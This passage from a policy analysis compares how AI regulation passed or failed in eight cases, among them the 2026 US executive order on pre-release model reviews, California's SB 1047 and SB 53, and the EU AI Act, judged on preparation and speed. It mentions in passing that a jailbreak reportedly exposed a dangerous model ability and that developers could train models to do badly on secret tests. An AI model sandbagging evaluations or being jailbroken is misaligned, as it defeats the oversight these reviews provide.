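In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its co-chair is Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the federal personnel office. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the force would work for 120 days, so its recommendations are due around early February 2027.

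The task force includes the same factions that fought over the order in May. Bessent and Wiles favour some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry that it would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor suggested the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. He and other officials also trust companies to regulate themselves, with outside auditors reporting directly to company boards. They argue that securities law would give these reports force, presumably because investors can sue a company that misleads them about a known risk. This would not help people outside the company who were harmed by a model its investors were happy with.

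The reviews continued, and by October they had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department was managing them, although the order had given the central decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to Commerce. This suggests that Commerce's existing agreements and experience mattered more than the division of work officials had negotiated in May.

### The charge of licensing without rules

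The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, although no single step had created one. Its paper, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, lists the powers involved: officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model. Its author, Adam Conner, worried that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one party's campaign a better model than the other's before an election. He did not claim that either had happened.

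Critics on the right agreed that the rules were missing. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that published *What Should Be Done* (2026), complained in a post on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. This is a serious defect even for someone who supports licensing, because a developer cannot build safeguards to an unknown standard and a court cannot easily tell whether officials treated two companies alike. In the spring, officials had supervised access to Mythos much more closely than access to GPT-5.5, although the two models had similar abilities.

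The administration's best defence is that it had no time. In June thousands of flaws were still open to attack, the classified tests were not ready, and a jailbreak had apparently made a dangerous ability available to the public. Waiting for Congress would have meant leaving the model online for months or years. Conner himself accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and Transformer's writer thought governments probably should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic had also argued for such a power, though not for using it without a formal process.

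This defence applies much better to the emergency in June than to the secrecy in August. By August, nearly four months had passed since the Mythos announcement, and the administration had written a framework but chosen not to publish it. It has a legitimate reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on them or attackers could learn from them. But it could still publish the threshold, the time limits, the criteria for trusted partners and a way to appeal. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who supported the order, proposed a similar arrangement, with a private NSA test that anyone could submit a model to.

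Kupor's argument that fixed rules would soon be out of date is also only a partial answer, because a published framework can be updated every few months as long as companies know which version applies to them.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted some of this in May, when the order seemed unlikely to be signed. They warned that without a settled process the government would deal with each model privately and overreach when a real threat arrived. Trump signed the order a week later, but the process was still two months from completion when officials decided they had to act. If the government had written a framework before Mythos, when Commerce already had its first testing agreements, officials might have had published criteria to apply in June. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but made a related complaint that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something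 it hastily dismantled".

| | |
|---|---|
| Opened | 7 April 2026 (announcement of Mythos Preview) |
| Closed | 2 June 2026 (signature), after 56 days |
| Lead times, CAISI | Text: at least 15 months for agreements on access before release, none for the order itself; organisation: about two years five months; relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI: at least 15 months |
| Lead times, Sacks | Text: none; relationship: over nine months, as Trump's AI adviser |
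| Reaction times | CAISI: 28 days (new testing agreements); Ball and Frazier: about four weeks (proposal); Bannon: about six weeks (letter); Sacks: about 44 days (call to Trump) |
| Who changed the result | Anthropic: the attention to hacking abilities (strong evidence). Sacks: the cancelled signing (strong evidence), the cut to 30 days (moderate evidence). Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross: the order's revival (moderate evidence, unnamed officials). Musk and Zuckerberg: the cancelled signing (weak evidence, denied). Ball and Frazier: the framework's design (weak evidence) |
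| What survives today | The order, the unpublished framework and the reviews run by Commerce |

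## How preparation and speed compare across the eight cases

The eight windows lasted from 28 days, for the last month of talks on the EU's AI Act, to 192 days, for the British testing institute. The table combines the eight closing records. Opposing sides have separate rows where the record gives dates for both, and measures with different dates also have separate rows. The sign ≈ marks an estimate, "unknown" means there is no public date, and all lead times are minimums.

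| Case | Window | Who, and what they got | Text | People | Relationships | First step | What survives in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 179 days | RAND: a duty to report large training runs | 15 days | ≈ 4 years | 2 years 2 months | Unknown | The 10²⁶ threshold in state law and the testing institute; the duty ended in January 2025 |
| UK testing institute, 2023 | 192 days | Sunak's advisers and Hogarth: the institute | ≈ 6 weeks for the taskforce, none for the institute | ≈ 5 years (Hogarth) | Unknown | 55 days (Hogarth) | The institute, without legal powers |
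| EU AI Act, 2023 | 28 days | Parliament: binding duties for AI models | ≈ 7 months | Over a year | Formal party to the talks | Opened the window by walking out | The duties, the two tiers and the 10²⁵ threshold |
| | | Mistral and Aleph Alpha: an open-source exemption | None | ≈ 7 months (Mistral) | ≈ 5 months | 6 days (Mistral) | The exemption |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 31 days | Opponents: the veto | None | Several months | At least 14 days, probably years | Before the window opened | Nothing in force from the bill itself |
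| | | Wiener and the sponsors: no law | Over 11 months | At least 17 months | Unknown | Unknown | Several provisions, through SB 53 |
| SB 53, 2025 | 104 days | Wiener and the sponsors: a transparency law | Over 16 months | At least 27 months | Unknown | 22 days | The whole law |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | ≈ 6 months | Hochul: a rewrite on California's model | None | Unknown | Made the decision herself | Unknown | The law, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
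| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | 51 days | Opponents: its removal | None | Years | Up to ≈ 20 years | At most 46 days | The states' power to regulate AI |
| | | Thierer and Cruz: no ban | Over 11 months | Over 2 years (Thierer) | At least 38 days | 25 days (Cruz) | Preemption in drafts only |
| EU amendment, 2026: delay | 169 days | Germany and industry: later dates, a machinery exemption | 27 days (Germany) | Unknown | Formal party to the talks (Germany) | 89 days (DIGITALEUROPE) | The new dates |
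| EU amendment, 2026: nudification ban | ≈ 18 weeks | Spain and France: the ban | None | Unknown | Formal parties to the talks | ≈ 6 weeks | The ban, in application since 2 December |
| US executive order, 2026 | 56 days | The Commerce Department's testers: reviews before release | At least 15 months for testing agreements, none for the order | ≈ 2 years 5 months | At least 15 months | 28 days | The order, the unpublished framework and the reviews |
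| | | Sacks: 60 fewer days of review | None | Unknown | Over 9 months | ≈ 44 days | The 30-day limit |

In every row that gives both figures, the people involved had started work before the text existed. This is partly unavoidable, since people study a subject before they draft a law on it, but some of the gaps are very long. RAND's staff had worked on AI policy for about four years before the reporting duty first appeared in public. Hogarth had followed the field for about five years but had no plan for a testing institute.

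The age of a text was a poor predictor of its success. SB 1047 and the ban on state AI laws both developed from texts more than eleven months old, and both failed. The British institute, the nudification ban and the 2026 executive order had no text when their windows opened, and all three succeeded. Their drafters already worked in government. Sunak's advisers and Trump's staff worked for the person who would decide, and Spain and France had votes in the Council. Such insiders can start writing when the window opens, but a think tank also has to find a decision maker who will read its draft, so it gains more from having a draft ready.

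Moving first made little difference either. In the fight over state AI laws, Cruz took his first step after 25 days and his Republican opponents took up to 46 days to take theirs, but the opponents won. Speed mattered more at the end. Critics found the flaw in the compromise between Cruz and Blackburn within about a day, and Sacks reached Trump on the morning of the planned signing. The table counts reaction time from the opening of a window, so it leaves out these late moves and probably understates how much speed mattered.

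Some lead times depend heavily on which opening date is used. If the window for the 2023 order opened with ChatGPT's release, RAND had no text ready at that point. If the window for SB 1047 opened when Wiener introduced the bill, his outline was about five months old by then. In both cases, the people still had a longer lead time than the texts.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

The two California bills come closest to a controlled comparison. Scott Wiener wrote both, Gavin Newsom decided on both, and both covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Two of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. On the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsors promised to continue their efforts (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

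Preparation explains how Wiener could rewrite SB 53 within 22 days of the expert report, but not why Newsom signed it, since SB 1047, which he vetoed, was also well prepared. SB 53 required less of companies. SB 1047 placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, while SB 53 covers only developers. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the July version of SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could. In September Wiener also added a ban on local regulation of frontier models, so companies would not face separate local rules.

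Newsom's situation had also changed. In 2024 he faced lobbying so intense that he said the bill "had created its own weather system", as quoted in *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM. In 2025 he had a report he had commissioned, and his staff helped negotiate the text. The companies also had less to lose. After SB 53 became law, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat the company as compliant because it had signed the EU's voluntary code, according to *Risk Assessment* in The New Republic.

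Wiener was probably able to try again quickly because he had prepared, and his large concessions probably secured the governor's signature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about the risks the law covers because it considers them unimportant. The governor's involvement also changed between the two bills, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the lighter duties.

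### The executive orders of 2023 and 2026

Both presidents could act without anyone else's consent, but Trump's window was less than a third as long as Biden's. Officials had more to build on in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had renegotiated the 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's AI plan. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order would mostly add coordination to that arrangement. Officials also considered a review process similar to Britain's, according to a report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The preparation for Trump's order therefore drew on a testing body founded under Biden and possibly on another founded under Sunak.

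The faster pace had other causes besides preparation. Officials in 2026 were responding to a particular model that could break into widely used software, while Biden's staff had been preparing for models that did not yet exist. The 2026 order was also voluntary, so it placed fewer demands on companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights nevertheless considers it a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, because of the 2026 order's test for dangerous abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

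The two administrations also moved in opposite directions. Biden obtained voluntary commitments in July 2023 and imposed a reporting duty in October. Trump's administration used compulsory export controls in June 2026, then announced an industry accord and another executive order in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

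### The EU negotiations of 2023 and 2026

Both EU laws went through a trilogue with a known deadline. The Parliament entered the 2023 trilogue with a text several months old and kept a weaker version of it, while Spain and France started without a text in 2026 and obtained a new prohibition. The 2026 case is weaker evidence against preparation than it appears, because the drafters took the main definitions from two directives and from data protection law. In 2023 legislators had much less existing law on general-purpose models to copy.

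Governments also disagreed more in 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for AI models but lacked a fourth government to help them block the Act. In 2026, France, Germany and Spain had a fourth government, Slovakia, on their side, but no government defended nudification apps, and the doubters worried mainly about delay and duplication.

Democratic Audit's *Seizing political opportunity* (2016) describes research finding that the Commission proposes more laws when the preferences of key legislators move closer together. This fits the delay of the high-risk duties, which many governments wanted, but not the ban, which the Commission left out of its proposal although both the Parliament and the governments later supported it.

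### Blocking a measure and writing one

The opponents of SB 1047, the opponents of the ban on state AI laws, and David Sacks each stopped a measure without a text of their own. They needed access to a person who could stop the measure, or a seat in the chamber that would vote on it. Blocking a measure therefore takes much less drafting than writing a law, but it may not take less preparation overall, because some of the relationships behind these successes were many years old.

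A block may also be temporary. Sacks held up the 2026 order for 12 days. Newsom's veto lasted a year, until he signed a milder law. Opponents of the ban on state AI laws have kept it out of federal law for 17 months, but its supporters have tried again through the defence bill, an executive order and new drafts. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Opponents of a law have to defeat every attempt to pass it, because its supporters need to win only once. Some wins are easy to reverse, though, as when Trump cancelled Biden's order.

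### Technical knowledge and contacts

Britain had access to the AI companies in 2023 but almost nobody who could test their models. Hogarth largely fixed this within about four months. The United States still had this problem in 2026. Its testing institute has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American institute's, and its staff at more than three times. The White House made the shortage worse by removing the American institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days.

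Contacts were scarcer in the legislative cases. Wiener had a complete bill, well-known scientists and a majority in the legislature, but no known ally close to Newsom. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws had an experienced policy analyst and a committee chair, but too few allies among Republicans who distrusted technology companies. Technical content was often easier to find, as several groups were already using the 10²⁶ figure by autumn 2023.

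Contacts probably decided more of the eight results than knowledge did, while a lack of expertise limited what governments could do after the decision. But the dates for relationships are the least reliable in the table, because private meetings are harder to trace than published papers.

### What research on crises would predict

Petridou and colleagues studied policy entrepreneurs in three fast-burning crises, such as the September 11 attacks, and three creeping ones, such as the Covid-19 pandemic. They distinguish proactive entrepreneurs, who have a solution long before the crisis, from reactive ones, who act because events force them to. From the six cases they derived four expectations:

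- In a fast crisis, a proactive entrepreneur produces real innovation. After the Indian Ocean tsunami, a Sri Lankan civil engineer was able to promote changes in building practices.
- In a fast crisis, a reactive entrepreneur searches existing networks for a solution that is good enough, and changes less.
- In a creeping crisis, a reactive entrepreneur achieves gradual change.
- In a creeping crisis, a proactive entrepreneur works much as in normal politics, by building coalitions.

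Wiener's two bills fit the last expectation well. The nudification ban fits less well, because Spain and France obtained a new prohibition while reacting to a sudden scandal. Their first draft does look like a hasty solution, though, since it depended on the developer's intentions and would probably have missed Grok. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the Commerce Department already had testing agreements and outside experts soon had a proposal, but the resulting order mostly extended existing practice.

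These are hypotheses, and a few cases that fit poorly do not refute them. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) warn that the link between crises and policy change is often invoked but still lacks clear concepts and testable hypotheses. It is also debatable whether AI counts as a fast or a creeping crisis, and the prediction depends on the answer.

### Rival explanations

**Business power** could explain the veto of SB 1047, the cuts to SB 53, Hochul's rewrite and the EU's delay of the high-risk duties, but it fits the other results badly. The Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, the EU adopted binding duties that large companies had fought, and the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline. Companies also wanted different things, as Google and Microsoft did over the EU's tiers. Business influence explains the strictness of the laws better than it explains whether they passed.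 It is also hard to separate from preparation, because a company with permanent lobbyists has long-standing contacts on almost any subject.

**Veto points** should affect how long a window has to stay open. *Institutions in the politics of policy change* (Bolukbasi and Yıldırım, 2022) argues that change takes longer where more people can stop it. The table is not a fair test of this, because its 28 days for an EU law that needed many votes cover only the last month of a process that began in 2021. That figure makes the EU law seem faster than the British institute, which needed no vote and took 192 days. Veto points explain the content of the measures better than their speed. Sunak avoided them by giving his institute no legal powers, and Biden avoided Congress with a duty that his successor could cancel in a day. The laws that went through legislatures took longer but created duties that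 are harder to remove.

**The decision maker's own interests** can explain almost any result afterwards, so they are useful only where they were visible in advance. Newsom had worried publicly about a "chilling effect" before he vetoed SB 1047, which is reasonably good evidence. Trump's dislike of regulation would have predicted the cancelled signing in May 2026, but not the signature 12 days later. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that policy under Trump depended on whom he had talked to last. Interests also explain few of the details, such as why Trump accepted 30 days of review instead of 90.

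Luck played a large part in the nudification ban. If the Grok scandal had happened six months earlier, legislators would have had no proposal to attach the ban to. Six months later, they would already have finished negotiating. Luck also helped the ban on state AI laws when the Senate parliamentarian unexpectedly approved it, but the ban still failed. In these cases, luck better explains why an opportunity arose than who was able to use it.

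Eight cases are too few to measure how much each explanation contributed. The results also depend on one another, since SB 53 followed from SB 1047's failure and was the model for New York's law.

### The groups whose window never opened

The eight cases all come from windows that did open. Groups that prepared for years and never got a window are missing from the sample. Suppose that 40 groups each spend two years on a draft, that a window opens for eight of them, and that four get their text adopted. Anyone who studies only the open windows finds a success rate of

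4 ÷ 8 = 50%,

but a group deciding whether to start drafting needs to know that the overall rate is

4 ÷ 40 = 10%.

Much current work could end up missing from histories of successful preparation. For example, LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) has published a report on bringing technical experts into government during an AI-related national security crisis, and those histories will probably leave it out if no such crisis comes. A window can also open for a related idea and close before the prepared one is adopted. According to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*, Kevin Hassett's suggestion of reviewing AI models like medicines echoed an earlier proposal by Mike Posner of New York University. But neither version of the 2026 order made such a review compulsory.

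The missing groups matter a great deal for estimating what preparation is worth, but less for comparing two sides in the same window, such as Cruz and Blackburn. The sample also leaves out decisions that took years to reach, which probably makes speed look more important than it usually is. Preparation can also help open a window. Newsom appointed his expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and the group's report gave Wiener his next opportunity.

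### Leicht's case for building institutions first

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that people worried about frontier AI had expected too much from the policy window that ChatGPT opened. He thought the risks were real but that most of the dangerous abilities did not exist yet, so advocates had to describe future disasters vividly. Some officials came to see AI-assisted biological weapons as more urgent than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Such regulation also creates paperwork immediately, while its benefits come later and may be invisible.

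Leicht was also concerned about the political consequences for safety advocates. In Europe they had mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, but in the final negotiations they became associated with the whole AI Act, including its unpopular parts. In California their bill prompted opponents to organise, and those opponents would need less time to do so again.

He recommended concentrating on government testing institutes instead. These attract less resistance than regulation and build expertise, so officials already trust their advice when the next window opens. He acknowledged that this argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents first, and that anyone who believed the first window was the only one should have pushed harder.

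### How the argument has held up

Some of Leicht's warnings came true quickly. Trump revoked Biden's order seven weeks after the essay appeared, ending the reporting duty but not the testing institute. The opposition also became better organised and had a large political fund by 2025. As Leicht had hoped, the British institute had the staff and access to publish findings within six days when Anthropic announced Mythos.

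The American institute is a less encouraging example. It has been renamed twice since Biden's time and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. A more modest regulatory agenda in 2023 would probably not have prevented that, although Leicht had written that such institutes are vulnerable mainly when tied to contentious regulation.

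His concern about exaggerated warnings also looks weaker in one respect, because within seven months of his essay, California's expert group was citing new evidence that AI models posed a biological risk.

Britain comes closest to testing his strategy, since it built an institute and postponed regulation. Three years later the institute is respected and well funded, but the government still has no legal power to demand access to a model. Even the access it has by agreement may depend on Washington, because it is unclear whether the unpublished US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). California began with regulation and now has enforceable duties but no auditors to check whether companies fulfil them, so neither strategy has produced both expertise and legal power.

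### Early bills as drafts of later laws

The best reply to Leicht is that later measures drew much of their material from failed or weakened ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), Wiener began consulting experts in the spring of 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders were calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. The resulting bill failed, but SB 53 reused its provisions on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. Hochul used SB 53 to rewrite New York's law, and members of Congress borrowed from it in June 2026. If Wiener had waited until the risks were more tangible, those later drafters would have had less to copy.

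Supporters also deny that the early bills required too much. An article in Lawfare described SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as light and flexible, because companies would mainly have had to publish a safety plan and act reasonably. According to the Carnegie Endowment, supporters argued that SB 1047 merely formalised promises most developers had already made at the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. This defence somewhat understates the requirements of SB 1047, which would also have required a shutdown capability and yearly audits, and prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

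SB 1047's influence on the later texts is well documented, but that doesn't prove the ambitious version was necessary. Wiener could have introduced something like SB 53 in 2024. Newsom might have signed it a year earlier, and the opposition might have been smaller. But the veto led to the expert report that made the milder bill easier to sign. The record isn't enough to determine which effect was larger.

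In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht recommended preparing for the period after the 2026 midterm elections and passing something before the next primaries. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January and notes that candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The best-developed federal drafts deal mainly with catastrophic risks and the preemption of state laws, so the next window may open for a different problem.
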